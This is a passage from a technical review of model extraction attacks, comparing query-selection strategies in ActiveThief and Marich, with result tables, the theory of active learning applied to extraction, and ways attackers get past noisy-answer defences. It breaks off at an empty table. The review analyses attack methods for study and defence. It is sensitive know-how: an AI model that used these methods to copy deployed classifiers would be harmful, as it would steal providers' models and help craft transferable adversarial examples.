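Using probabilities to measure distance does help K-center cover the classes. The candidates farthest from an undecided center are the ones the substitute classifies confidently. These lie near the corners of the probability space, which has one corner for each class, so K-center tends to collect examples of every class that the substitute predicts. Noise queries lack this coverage. Pal, Gupta and colleagues report in *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF* that their digit classifier labelled 96.0% of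 noise images as a 6 and their CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 98.4% of them as a frog. By the formula used earlier for label information, an answer from either victim carried less than 0.3 bits. However, K-center can spread queries only over classes that the substitute already predicts. If the victim gave none of the seed pictures a certain label, the substitute has no examples of that class to learn from, and K-center cannot look for more.

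### DFAL

DeepFool Active Learning (DFAL) ranks inputs by how close they are to the substitute's decision boundary, where its label changes. Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) proposed it in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* because they distrusted the network's predicted probabilities. Adversarial examples show that a tiny change to an input can make a network give a different answer with high confidence, so an input may be very close to a boundary even when the prediction is confident.

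Nobody can compute the exact distance to the boundary of a deep network in reasonable time. DFAL approximates it with an algorithm for building adversarial examples, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed to find the smallest change that flips a classifier's label. For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the answer. If the sign of the score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ decides the class, the smallest change is

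$$r = -\frac{s(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w, \qquad \lVert r \rVert_2 = \frac{|s(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

For a linear classifier with two input features, $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, the point (2, 1) has a score of 5. Since $w$ has length 5, the point is at distance 5/5 = 1 from the boundary. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves the point to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is zero.

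A deep network is not linear, but close to any given input it behaves almost as if it were. DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the input, takes the step that would reach the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats the process from the new position until the label changes. With several classes, it estimates the distance to each competing class $k$ from the scores $z$ and their gradients, and moves towards the nearest:

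$$\frac{|z_k(x) - z_{\text{top}}(x)|}{\lVert \nabla z_k(x) - \nabla z_{\text{top}}(x) \rVert_2}$$

The gradients measure how quickly the scores change as the input changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that the result is the smallest possible change, but in their tests it was usually several times smaller than the change from a simpler one-step method.

The formula also explains why DFAL and entropy can rank pictures differently. Suppose a two-class substitute gives picture P a score gap of 2 and picture Q a gap of 1, giving top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. The uncertainty strategy would query Q. But if the gradient term is 10 for P and 2 for Q, P is an estimated 0.2 from the boundary and Q is 0.5 from it, so DFAL would query P. For the same reason, the probabilities of candidates A, B and C alone do not determine which one DFAL would choose.

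In ActiveThief, the attacker runs DeepFool on every remaining picture, measures the squared size of each change and queries the victim with the pictures that needed the smallest changes. The attacker uses the altered pictures only for this measurement and sends the victim the originals. Making the altered pictures requires the substitute's weights, which the attacker has, but not the victim's. The main burden is computing time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed about 0.2 seconds per picture for a small CIFAR-10 network on a 2015 laptop. At that rate, 100,000 pictures would take about six hours per round.

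In the original DFAL, Ducoffe and Precioso also add each altered picture to the training set with the same label as its source, so each label they obtain provides two training examples. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) also describes DFAL as a combination of selection and extra training data. ActiveThief, as Pal and colleagues describe it, uses only the selection. The extra examples would be riskier in an extraction attack. A human labeller would give a picture and its barely altered copy the same label, but the attacker wants to reproduce the victim's labels, and an alteration that changes the substitute's label sometimes changes the victim's too.

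Ducoffe and Precioso therefore provide only indirect evidence for the version in ActiveThief. They compared DFAL with random selection on three simple image tasks, using two networks for each. With 1,000 labels, the networks trained with DFAL were more accurate in all six cases, by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points, but some of that gain may have come from the additional training images.

DFAL is hard to apply to text because a word cannot be changed by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can. Pal and colleagues left both strategies that depend on DeepFool out of their text experiments.

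### Near-duplicates and uninformative queries

The uncertainty strategy and DFAL score each input separately, so neither accounts for the rest of the batch. Suppose the pool contains A2, a second photograph of the same scene as A, with probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33. Its entropy is almost equal to A's. An attacker who can query two inputs would send A and A2, although the second answer would probably repeat the first. DFAL has the same weakness because two nearly identical pictures are usually at nearly the same distance from the boundary. A large web collection may contain hundreds of similar pictures that all score well, and the attacker does not retrain until the batch is complete.

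Sener and Savarese tested how serious this is with a selection method that no real learner could use, because it needs the correct labels for the unlabelled pictures. They computed the network's actual error on each picture and made pictures with larger errors more likely to enter the batch. Random choice still did better. On a map of the network's features, large areas had no selected pictures, whereas the method they proposed covered the map evenly. Better estimates of uncertainty would therefore not have solved the problem.

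In Ducoffe and Precioso's tests, the uncertainty strategy did worst when labels were few. With 100 labels, it was less accurate than random choice in five of six comparisons, once by 25 percentage points. With 1,000 labels, it was more accurate in four of the six. A network trained on only 100 labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly, which may explain much of the early loss. ActiveThief avoids this stage by starting with at least 1,000 seed labels, although a task with 43 classes needs more labels than the tasks in those tests, which had two to ten classes.

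K-center avoids choosing both of two near-duplicates because the first becomes a center and rules out the second. But it does not account for whether an answer will be useful. In the example, it queries C, which the substitute already labels "no entry" with 98% probability. The substitute learns almost nothing from this query unless the victim returns a different label, which would expose a confident mistake that the uncertainty strategy would have missed.

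Pal and colleagues combined the two approaches in a fifth strategy. DFAL first selects the $\rho$ inputs closest to the substitute's boundary, and K-center then chooses the batch from among them. If DeepFool found that A and B need only small changes to flip their labels while C needs a large one, DFAL with $\rho = 2$ would discard C. K-center would then choose B, at a distance of 0.130 compared with A's 0.005. B is the only candidate of the three that neither uncertainty nor K-center alone would have chosen first.

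Pal and colleagues set $\rho$ equal to the total query budget in every experiment, which makes the first stage less strict as the budget grows. With 10,000 queries, DFAL keeps about a tenth of the pool, and K-center picks 700 inputs from it. With 30,000 queries, DFAL keeps about a third, many of them farther from any boundary, so the choice depends more on K-center. They do not report tests of other values of $\rho$. The combination of DFAL and K-center did best in more of their image experiments than any other strategy, usually by small margins.

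### Uncertainty about inputs outside the victim's classes

In ordinary active learning, a classifier may be uncertain about an input because the input is ambiguous, as with a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, or because the classifier was trained on too few similar examples. More labels help only in the second case. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and that a single network's entropy may not correctly rank inputs by the second kind. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) quotes several papers and talks that raise similar doubts.

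An extraction attack changes this distinction. Two people may label the ambiguous digit differently, but a victim model normally returns the same label whenever it receives the same picture, even if the picture is a photograph of a kitchen. More queries could therefore, in principle, remove any uncertainty the substitute has about the victim's answers. But the attacker needs the answers to improve the substitute on traffic signs, and answers about kitchens may not do that.

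Suppose a kitchen photograph has the same probabilities as candidate B, 0.50 for no entry and 0.49 for stop. The victim may separate the two classes by a feature that the substitute has not yet learned, such as a pale horizontal bar on a red background. A photograph of a red oven with a steel handle could then teach the substitute something that also applies to signs. If the victim's answer is arbitrary, however, it will help only with other kitchens. Entropy cannot distinguish these cases, because it is 0.74 in both. DFAL cannot distinguish them either, because it measures the distance to the substitute's boundary among photographs, not whether that boundary continues among signs.

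Arbitrary answers to nonsense text appear to be common, judging by the five BERT victims that Krishna and colleagues compared. The certainty reward in Knockoff Nets could help an attacker avoid such queries, but it depends on the victim's probabilities, which the attacker learns only after paying for the query.

A classifier's low entropy on a picture does not show that the picture is relevant. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently labels an aeroplane because the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. They argue that high entropy is equally poor evidence that an input comes from outside the training distribution.

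The substitute is trained on web photographs and the victim on traffic signs, so a new photograph from the pool resembles the substitute's training data but not the victim's. Even a perfect measure of what the substitute has yet to learn about the pool would leave out traffic signs, the inputs on which the attacker most needs it to agree with the victim. An attacker with a few unlabelled photographs of signs could check the substitute's predictions on them directly, but ActiveThief assumes that the attacker has none.

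## How much active learning added in ActiveThief

Pal and colleagues compared ActiveThief's query-selection strategies with random selection from the same pool, using three image classifiers and three text classifiers as victims.

### Victims, pools and budgets

The image victims classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10) and 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Two of the three text victims classified film reviews as positive or negative, one using single sentences (MR) and the other full reviews (IMDB). The third classified news items by topic (AG News). Each victim returned only its top label, and the query budget ranged from 10,000 to 30,000 in steps of 5,000.

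For comparison, Pal and colleagues trained one substitute on the victim's labels for the whole pool, about 120,000 ImageNet photographs or 89,000 Wikipedia samples. They trained another on its labels for 100,000 noise queries of random pixels or random words. The scores measure how often each substitute agreed with the victim on the victim's test set.

| Victim | Noise (100,000) | Random choice (30,000) | Best strategy (30,000) | Full pool |
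|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.56% | 97.36% | 98.18% | 98.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62% | 76.82% | 78.36% | 84.99% |
| Traffic signs | 45.53% | 83.84% | 86.71% | 93.68% |
| MR | 75.79% | 82.36% | 83.96% | 86.21% |
| IMDB | 53.23% | 79.23% | 82.90% | 86.38% |
| AG News | 35.50% | 84.20% | 87.04% | 90.07% |

### Natural data and selection

Switching from noise to randomly chosen photographs or text raised agreement by 44 points on average, with less than a third as many queries. The best active learning strategy added another 2.2 points. On CIFAR-10, natural data added 66.2 points and active learning added 1.5. Variety within the natural data also seems to matter. Pal and colleagues got consistently lower agreement when they used the CIFAR-10 photographs as the pool for attacking other victim models, though they omit the figures.

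Noise queries worked better against some models than others. The CIFAR-10 copy did about as well as always predicting the same one of the ten classes. The traffic-sign copy reached 45.53%, far above the 2% expected from guessing evenly among 43 classes. This is hard to explain, because Pal and colleagues say in their supplement that the sign classifier's answers to noise were about as lopsided as those of the other image victims. On MR, 100,000 random-word queries produced almost the same agreement as 10,000 random Wikipedia samples (75.79% and 76.45%), but on IMDB they barely beat chance. MR sentences average 20 words and IMDB reviews 237, so length may be part of the reason.

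The paper's summary figure, a 3.4-fold improvement over noise, is little evidence of how much active learning helped. It matches the average ratio between the full-pool and noise columns, and an attacker who queries the full pool selects nothing. In a better comparison from the paper's 2019 version, Pal and colleagues report that 30,000 selected queries gave 4.70 times the agreement of noise on image tasks and 2.11 times on text tasks. The same results give ratios of 4.47 and 1.94 for randomly chosen queries.

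### Gains and losses by strategy

Active learning helped most clearly on digits and traffic signs. With 10,000 queries, K-center raised agreement on MNIST from 91.64% to 95.80%, about what random choice achieved with 20,000. On traffic signs, K-center with 20,000 queries (83.59%) nearly matched random choice with 30,000 (83.84%). Either saving would shorten the attack by ten days for an attacker limited to 1,000 free queries a day. On CIFAR-10, the gain at 10,000 queries was 0.45 points, and K-center with 20,000 queries did worse than random choice with 25,000.

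The "best strategy" column overstates the gain from active learning because it takes the highest of several scores on a test set that the attacker does not have. A real attacker must choose one strategy beforehand. K-center would have been a reasonable choice. It beat random choice in 28 of the 30 combinations of victim and budget, and its average gain over all 30 was 2.0 points. On images, DFAL combined with K-center came first more often than K-center alone, but both gained 1.8 points on average. DFAL alone gained 1.3 points on images, and uncertainty gained 0.4. On text, uncertainty gained 1.9 points and K-center 2.1. These two results may be so close because the strategies' choices probably overlap on two-class tasks.

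Some strategies did worse than random choice in some comparisons. Uncertainty did worse in six of its fifteen image comparisons, including one on traffic signs with 15,000 queries, where it was 3.8 points worse. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries, every strategy except K-center did worse than random choice, and the combined strategy was 2.2 points worse.

Pal and colleagues report one score for each setting, without repeated runs or error bars, and the scores vary enough for this to matter. On IMDB, the score for random choice fell from 78.79% with 15,000 queries to 74.70% with 20,000, although more labels should help. The uncertainty strategy's largest gain, 7.1 points, is also at 20,000 queries, so much of it probably comes from the poor result for random choice. Luck is less likely to explain K-center's 28 wins, even though the runs share victim models and so are not fully independent.

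Skipping the rounds of retraining probably did not put the random strategy at a disadvantage. Shukla (2020) states in *Model Extraction and Active Learning*, a thesis on the same experiments, that the reported scores come from the end of the last round. The final comparison is therefore between models trained from scratch on the same number of labels.

### Two victims missing from the published paper

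The 2019 version included two more victim models, and selection had a larger advantage on both. One classified small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and the other sorted questions by the type of answer they call for (QC).

| Victim | Random choice (30,000) | Best strategy (30,000) | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.57% | 83.38% | 84.17% |
| QC | 60.40% | 71.80% | 77.80% |

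On Fashion-MNIST, the best strategy beat random choice by 9 to 14 points at every budget. The gains on QC ranged from 3 to 11 points, but the QC test set has only 500 questions, so one point is only five questions. Pal and colleagues do not explain why selection helped so much on Fashion-MNIST. One possibility is that the target model rarely assigns some of the clothing labels to random web photographs, so a strategy that spreads its queries over the predicted classes has more imbalance to correct. They did not publish the label distribution needed to test this.

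### The 2021 rerun

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), much the same group, repeated the comparison in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*. As a first step in testing a detector, they attacked undefended victims with all five strategies. The victims classified clothing (Fashion-MNIST), traffic signs and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Only the differences between strategies are comparable with the earlier results, because the group measured accuracy instead of agreement, used smaller networks, and stopped training after 10 passes without improvement instead of 100.

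Averaged over the five budgets from 10,000 to 30,000 queries, the gains over random choice, in percentage points, were:

| Strategy | Clothing | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | +5.2 | +3.2 | −3.2 |
| K-center | +8.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| DFAL | +3.7 | +3.6 | +0.1 |
| DFAL and K-center | +7.7 | +2.7 | +0.5 |

The rerun reproduced the large gain on clothing but not the ranking of the strategies. In the original traffic-sign experiments, K-center gained 3.3 points on average and uncertainty lost 0.1. In the rerun, uncertainty gained 3.2 points and K-center only 0.4, so an attacker who chose K-center based on the first paper would have gained little on this victim.

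Individual results are even more erratic. With 10,000 queries on clothing, random choice reached 65.06%, K-center 77.71% and DFAL 60.04%. With 5,000 more queries, DFAL rose to 76.39% and K-center fell to 74.89%. On house numbers with 15,000 queries, random choice beat all four strategies by at least 4 points, then dropped from 74.34% to 71.78% at the next budget.

Pal and colleagues fixed the random seeds and applied a software patch to make the graphics hardware behave more consistently. They say that results on different servers agreed within a margin of error, but they do not give the margin. Fixing the seeds makes a run easier to reproduce but does not measure how the result would change with other seeds.

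The best strategy's lead over random choice was smaller with 100,000 queries than with 30,000 on all three victim models. It fell from 12.3 points to 3.5 on clothing, from 6.9 to 0.9 on traffic signs and from 3.3 to 0.8 on house numbers. These figures come from the appendix. For the combined strategy on signs and house numbers, the main text lists accuracies of 93.96% and 92.57%, while the appendix lists 84.45% and 82.49%. The appendix gives the higher pair as transferability scores, so the main table probably contains a copying error.

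### The same strategies with problem-domain data

If the mismatch between web photographs and the victim's task limits how much selection helps, the same strategies should gain more from a pool that fits the task. Shukla also ran the strategies as ordinary active learning, with correctly labelled pictures from the target dataset. On CIFAR-10, K-center raised accuracy from 77.39% to 80.80% with 10,000 labels. Its average gain over budgets of 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 was 3.0 points of accuracy, compared with 1.4 points of agreement when the pool was ImageNet.

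That fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because the ordinary learner used a different, larger network and 20,000 labels covered half of its training data. The clothing results count against the explanation. With 2,000 problem-domain labels, the best strategy beat random choice by 3.2 points, a much smaller gain than selection from ImageNet gave with its larger budgets.

### Is 30% of the pool enough?

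Pal and colleagues write that ActiveThief, using only 30% of the pool, reaches agreement comparable to what the full pool gives. The largest budget was 25% of the photographs and about a third of the text. The claim is fair on MNIST, where the best strategy came within 0.4 points of the full pool, but on the three text victims the best strategy fell short by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

The claim is too strong for the other two image victims. On a test set of about 12,000 traffic signs, the copy trained on selected queries disagreed with the victim on roughly 1,600, compared with 760 for the copy trained on the full pool, a gap of 7.0 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the copy trained on selected queries disagreed with the victim 44% more often than the full-pool copy did. Active learning closed only 29% of the gap between random selection and the full pool on traffic signs, and 19% on CIFAR-10.

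More data still helped near the top of the range. In the 2019 version, a full pool of 100,000 photographs gave 81.57% on CIFAR-10, while the 120,000 in the published paper gave 84.99%. This 3.4-point difference is larger than any strategy's gain over random choice on CIFAR-10, although part of it could come from variation between training runs.

### Probabilities compared with selection

The attacker gains much more on some tasks if the victim returns its probabilities. Pal and colleagues compared answers with and without probabilities at a budget of 10,000 queries, using the best strategy for each victim. The random-choice column comes from their main results.

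| Victim | Random choice, labels | Best strategy, labels | Best strategy, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.64% | 95.80% | 98.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.75% | 64.20% | 77.29% |
| Traffic signs | 67.72% | 72.71% | 86.90% |

On CIFAR-10, receiving probabilities instead of labels added 13.1 points, while selecting queries by active learning instead of at random added 0.5. On traffic signs, probabilities added 14.2 points and selection added 5.0. For both victims, 10,000 queries answered with probabilities gave a better copy than 30,000 random queries answered with labels. On MNIST, selection added more than probabilities did (4.2 points versus 2.8), but there was little left to gain after selection. Pal and colleagues do not report results for random queries answered with probabilities, so it is unclear how much selection would add when each answer contains more information.

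ActiveThief also doubled the number of selection rounds from ten to twenty while keeping the budget at 10,000 queries. This halved the size of each batch, so the attacker could use the victim's answers sooner, but it required about twice as many training runs. Agreement rose by 0.9 points on MNIST and by less than 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In the 2019 version, the same change raised agreement on Fashion-MNIST by 5.3 points. Large batches therefore lowered agreement on Fashion-MNIST, but they do not explain the small gains from active learning on CIFAR-10.

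### Adversarial examples from the copies

Pal and colleagues also measured transferability, the scout's main concern, using a one-step method that shifts pixels by a quarter of the brightness range, a large and visible change. They compared ActiveThief with an attack that Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, which starts from a few problem-domain pictures and perturbs them to make more queries. ActiveThief had a budget of 10,000 queries, and the older attack used 9,600 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 13,760 on signs.

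| Source of the copy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot attack | 40.28% | 82.61% | 84.83% |
| ActiveThief, random choice | 49.77% | 85.76% | 93.41% |
| ActiveThief, K-center | 47.75% | 85.26% | 93.45% |
| ActiveThief, DFAL | 59.55% | 84.25% | 93.83% |
| ActiveThief, DFAL and K-center | 53.08% | 84.30% | 93.34% |

Copies made from off-topic photographs transferred better than the older attack's copies, even though that attack had some pictures of the right kind. Choosing the photographs at random was enough to beat the older attack on all three victim models. DFAL added almost 10 points over random choice on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 every strategy did slightly worse than random choice, and on signs all the scores were within half a point of each other.

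Transferability in the 2021 rerun was similarly uneven. With 30,000 queries, random choice scored highest on house numbers (89.95%), and the five strategies were within 1.3 points of each other on traffic signs. On clothing, K-center reached 84.47%, but the combined strategy reached 71.16%, lower than random choice at 73.60%.

### When the architectures differ

In every comparison between strategies, the attacker knew the victim's architecture. Pal and colleagues dropped this assumption in separate tests that used the full pool. They varied the number of convolution blocks (groups of layers that extract image features) from two to four in both the victim and the substitute.

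Giving the substitute a different number of blocks from the victim often lowered agreement by more than query selection had raised it. On traffic signs, agreement with a two-block victim was 95.02% for a two-block substitute and 86.88% for a four-block one. On MNIST, no mismatch lowered agreement by more than 1.6 points. An exact match was not always best, since the four-block sign classifier was copied better by a three-block substitute (86.50%) than by a four-block one (84.69%). Pal and colleagues attribute the losses to substitutes that are too simple to fit the victim's answers or complex enough to overfit them. The 2019 version includes a larger drop on Fashion-MNIST, from 87.15% to 75.26%, when a four-block network copied a two-block victim.

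For text, ActiveThief paired a convolutional network with a recurrent one, which reads words in sequence. Agreement between victim and substitute ranged from 84.80% to 93.01% across the pairings. The recurrent substitute even copied the convolutional AG News victim better than a convolutional substitute did (92.62% versus 90.07% agreement).

These tests used every input in the pool, so they show how a mismatch in architecture affects training but not how it affects the choice of queries. A substitute with the wrong architecture could also choose worse queries, and Pal and colleagues did not test whether active learning would still beat random choice in that case.

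## Marich and the theory of choosing queries

Active learning improved ActiveThief's copies by about two points on average, and some strategies did worse than random choice. But for certain simple classifiers, theorists have proved that a learner that chooses its examples needs hundreds of times fewer of them. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) applied those results to extraction attacks in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*.

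### Extraction as active learning

In this framework, an active learner has a rule for which inputs it may query, a strategy for choosing the next query based on the answers so far, and a stopping condition.

In an extraction attack, the attacker knows the family of models $F$ to which the victim $f$ belongs, such as all linear classifiers, but not which member it is. After at most $q$ queries, the attacker outputs a copy $g$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the procedure an $\varepsilon$-extraction attack with complexity $q$ and confidence $\gamma$ if

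$$\Pr[\text{Err}(g) \le \varepsilon] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in F$$

where Err is a measure of the copy's error that the experimenter fixes in advance. The attack has to work on every member of the family, including the awkward ones.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume query synthesis instead of selection from a pool, because they consider it the best match for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's data and can send any input. Their main observation is that if a query-synthesis algorithm reaches error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ after $q$ queries, an attacker can run it against the victim with the same guarantee. Any progress in query synthesis therefore also improves extraction attacks.

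### Ten queries or a thousand

The simplest victim model takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a secret threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose its test inputs are spread evenly over that range.

An attacker who chooses queries can use binary search. The first query is 0.5, and if the answer is 1, the threshold is below 0.5, so the next query is 0.25. Each answer halves the interval that contains the threshold. After ten queries the interval has length 1/1,024, so a copy that uses any threshold in that interval mislabels fewer than 0.1% of inputs.

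With random queries, the attacker could place the copy's threshold at the highest number that the victim labelled 0. The error then exceeds 0.001 if no query landed within 0.001 below the true threshold. For 1,000 random queries, the chance of this is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 queries. Most of them are wasted, because an attacker who knows that 0.4 gets the label 0 can predict the label of 0.2.

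The same gap appears for halfspaces, which are linear classifiers with two classes. The victim labels an input $x$ with $d$ features by the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a secret list of weights with length 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give these query counts for a copy that differs from the victim on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

| Queries | Number sufficient |
|---|---|
| Drawn at random | $O\!\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ |
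| Chosen by active learning | $\tilde{O}\!\left(d\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$ |

The symbol $O$ leaves out constant factors, and $\tilde{O}$ also leaves out smaller logarithmic factors and the dependence on the failure probability $\delta$. With 64 features and an error of 0.001, the leading terms are about 440,000 and 440. The lower count requires well-behaved data, such as inputs with a bell-shaped distribution.

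An attacker can't do much better than the second row. As Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) point out in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, describing a halfspace to within error $\varepsilon$ takes about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, and a binary label carries at most one bit.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a query-synthesis algorithm on real datasets. It needs about $2d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, where $\varepsilon$ is now the distance between the copy's weights and the victim's. For a classifier of digit images with 64 features, 900 queries reduced that distance to 0.0001. The attack used only labels and would cost nine cents at Amazon's price of 0.0001 dollars per query.

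They also attacked support vector machines with curved boundaries. At each step, the attacker generated random inputs and queried the one closest to the current copy's boundary. This took 5 to 224 times fewer queries than an earlier attack, though the copy was 3 to 4 points less accurate on three of the four datasets. They offer no guarantee for deep networks, because working out which networks remain possible after each answer is very complicated.

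### Noisy answers

If a provider tries to stop such attacks by making each answer wrong with a fixed probability below one half, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a more efficient algorithm to copy the digit classifier when 40% of the answers were wrong. This took 36,546 queries, which would cost $3.65.

A second defence stopped the active learners but not an attacker who sent random queries. The server drew slightly different weights for every answer, which mainly affects the answers for inputs near the boundary. Active learners concentrate their queries there, so the answers they received were close to random. An attacker who sent random inputs could still recover the direction of the weights by flipping the sign of the inputs labelled negative and averaging them all, but needed about 10 million queries to reach an error of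 0.001.

Out-of-domain attackers have a milder version of this problem when the victim's answers are arbitrary.

### The cost of choosing from a pool

ActiveThief's attacker chooses queries from a fixed collection of photographs, which makes it weaker than an attacker who can construct inputs. Wang and Dughmi's *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) explains how much weaker it can be, using halfspaces whose boundary need not pass through the origin.

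In a pool of 1,000 points arranged on a circle, a straight line can separate any one point from the rest. If the victim labels only one point positive, each negative answer rules out just one candidate, so the attacker may need close to 1,000 queries to find it. An attacker who can also query locations between and outside the points can find the line by a kind of binary search. In two dimensions, the worst case is on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries from a pool and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with constructed inputs.

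Choosing inputs freely does not always help. If a victim answers 1 only inside a short interval on a line, each query outside the interval returns 0 and shows only that the interval does not contain that point. Wang and Dughmi show that neither kind of active learning exponentially reduces the number of queries needed in this case. A neural network can also represent such a function, so binary search offers no general guarantee for networks.

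Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a similar limit for bell-shaped data, not only for worst cases like the circle, which might be rare in practice. With a pool of $m$ inputs, an active learner needs at least about $d/(\varepsilon \log m)$ labels, compared with about $d/\varepsilon$ for choosing inputs at random. This bound falls only with the logarithm of the pool's size, so a substantial saving requires a pool that grows exponentially with the number of features, $d$.

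The difficulty comes from rare labels. If the victim gives a label to a share $p$ of the inputs, the learner needs about $1/p$ queries to find the first example. When the number of features $d$ is large, that example helps little in finding the next, and the learner needs roughly $d$ examples before their average points in a useful direction. The proof covers only halfspaces, but attackers who query image classifiers with web photographs may have a similar problem when the victim seldom returns some labels.

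### Low error on the wrong inputs

Like the bound behind K-center, even these weaker results cover only inputs from the same distribution as the pool. Suppose the secret threshold is 0.3 and the victim's real inputs lie between 0 and 0.6, but the attacker's pool contains only numbers from 0.5 to 1. The victim labels everything in the pool 1, so a copy with a threshold of 0.5 is perfect on the pool but mislabels inputs between 0.3 and 0.5, a third of the range of the victim's real inputs. No selection strategy can fix this, because every query in the pool gets the same answer.

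Wang and Dughmi point out that a learner needs some access to the test distribution, because otherwise all the test inputs could lie in regions where its queries were uninformative.

The attack on halfspaces that needs few queries is an exception to this. Its constructed inputs need not look like digits, because the attacker knows that the victim is a halfspace. Unlike a deep network, a halfspace labels every possible input by one simple rule, determined by one set of weights, so what the attacker learns about artificial inputs also applies to digits.

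Even with halfspaces, a small distance between the weights does not always mean a small error. If most of the victim's real inputs lie very close to the boundary, shifting the boundary slightly changes many labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list this among the limitations of their attack.

Requiring a copy to match the victim on every possible input, the goal studied in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), avoids dependence on a test distribution. For neural networks this can be infeasible, as in the worst case that Jagielski and colleagues constructed. An attacker with a modest query budget and a pool of photographs has to rely on a selection rule with no guarantee on the victim's own inputs.

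### Marich's objective

Karmakar and Basu (2023) tried to derive a query-selection rule from a mathematical definition of a good copy. Their attack, *Marich*, chooses queries from a public dataset and needs only the victim's top label.

Karmakar and Basu call a copy distributionally equivalent to its victim if, for any distribution of queries, both models produce the same joint distribution of inputs and predicted labels. This is a stricter goal than agreement. If the victim gives "stop" a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives it 0.99, both models predict "stop" but their distributions differ. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

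They also define a second goal, a copy that shares as much information as possible with the victim. They relate both goals to one quantity, which the attacker tries to make large:

$$F = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(f(x), g(x))\big] + H(g(x))$$

The first term is the average loss $\ell$, which is high when the copy $g$ gives a low probability to the victim's label. The second is the entropy of the copy's predictions. The attacker can't optimise over all possible query distributions, so Marich alternates between choosing a batch of queries and training the copy. Karmakar and Basu call this a variational approach, meaning they optimise a bound on the goal instead of the goal itself.

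However, the bound does not hold in general. Karmakar and Basu claim that the divergence is never larger than the smallest achievable value of the loss minus the entropy. If a victim gives each input one label with certainty, and a copy gives that label a probability of 0.9 and one other label 0.1, the loss is 0.105 and the entropy is 0.325. The supposed upper bound is then −0.22 or lower, but a divergence can't be negative. The proof assumes that the copy's predictions have no more entropy than the victim's, which is false in this example.

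The formula for choosing queries also conflicts with the text and the algorithm, because it favors inputs with a small loss while they favor inputs with a large one. Favoring a large loss makes more sense for an attacker, since the copy learns most from queries it would have got wrong. Marich is therefore better understood as a practical rule than as the solution to the stated problem.

### Three filters in sequence

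The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker queries a few hundred random inputs and trains a first substitute on the answers.
2. From the remaining pool, the attacker keeps the $B$ inputs on which the substitute's predictions have the highest entropy.
3. The attacker computes how the entropy would change with each input feature, groups the inputs by these gradients into as many clusters as there are classes, and keeps 80% of the inputs. This step is meant to make the batch diverse.
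4. The attacker finds the earlier queries on which the substitute differs most from the victim's answers, and keeps the 80% of candidates that most resemble them.
5. The attacker queries the victim with the inputs that are left, trains the substitute further on all the answers collected so far, and returns to step 2.

With $B = 250$, the second filter leaves 200 inputs and the third leaves 160. The attacker usually runs ten rounds, and $B$ grows by 2% each round.

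The last filter is the main difference from ActiveThief's strategies, which rank inputs using only the substitute's outputs or weights. Marich also uses the victim's earlier answers to find inputs the substitute gets wrong. The attacker does not know the victim's answers to the new candidates, so Marich uses their similarity to past mistakes to estimate where the substitute will be wrong. This estimate may be poor for photographs, because the published algorithm compares the inputs themselves, and two pictures of the same object can have very different pixels.

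The order of the filters also affects which pictures are selected. Karmakar and Basu put entropy first because it takes the least computation. A picture that the substitute labels confidently but wrongly will usually fail this first test and never reach the mismatch filter. K-center could have selected such a picture.

The formulas for steps 3 and 4 add up each candidate's squared distances to all the cluster centers, or to all the past mistakes, and keep the candidates with the lowest totals. This favors candidates near the average of the centers, which would make a batch less diverse. The paper's text instead describes sampling from the clusters, so the formula may not match what Karmakar and Basu ran.

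### Results at equal budgets

Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with random choice, K-center and three uncertainty rules: entropy, least confidence and margin sampling. Least confidence picks inputs whose top probability is lowest, and margin sampling picks those with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities. All methods had the same number of queries. The table shows accuracies on the victim's task, taken from the appendix, and its last column gives the best of the four non-random baselines.

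| Victim and its accuracy | Copy | Query data | Queries | Marich | Random | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
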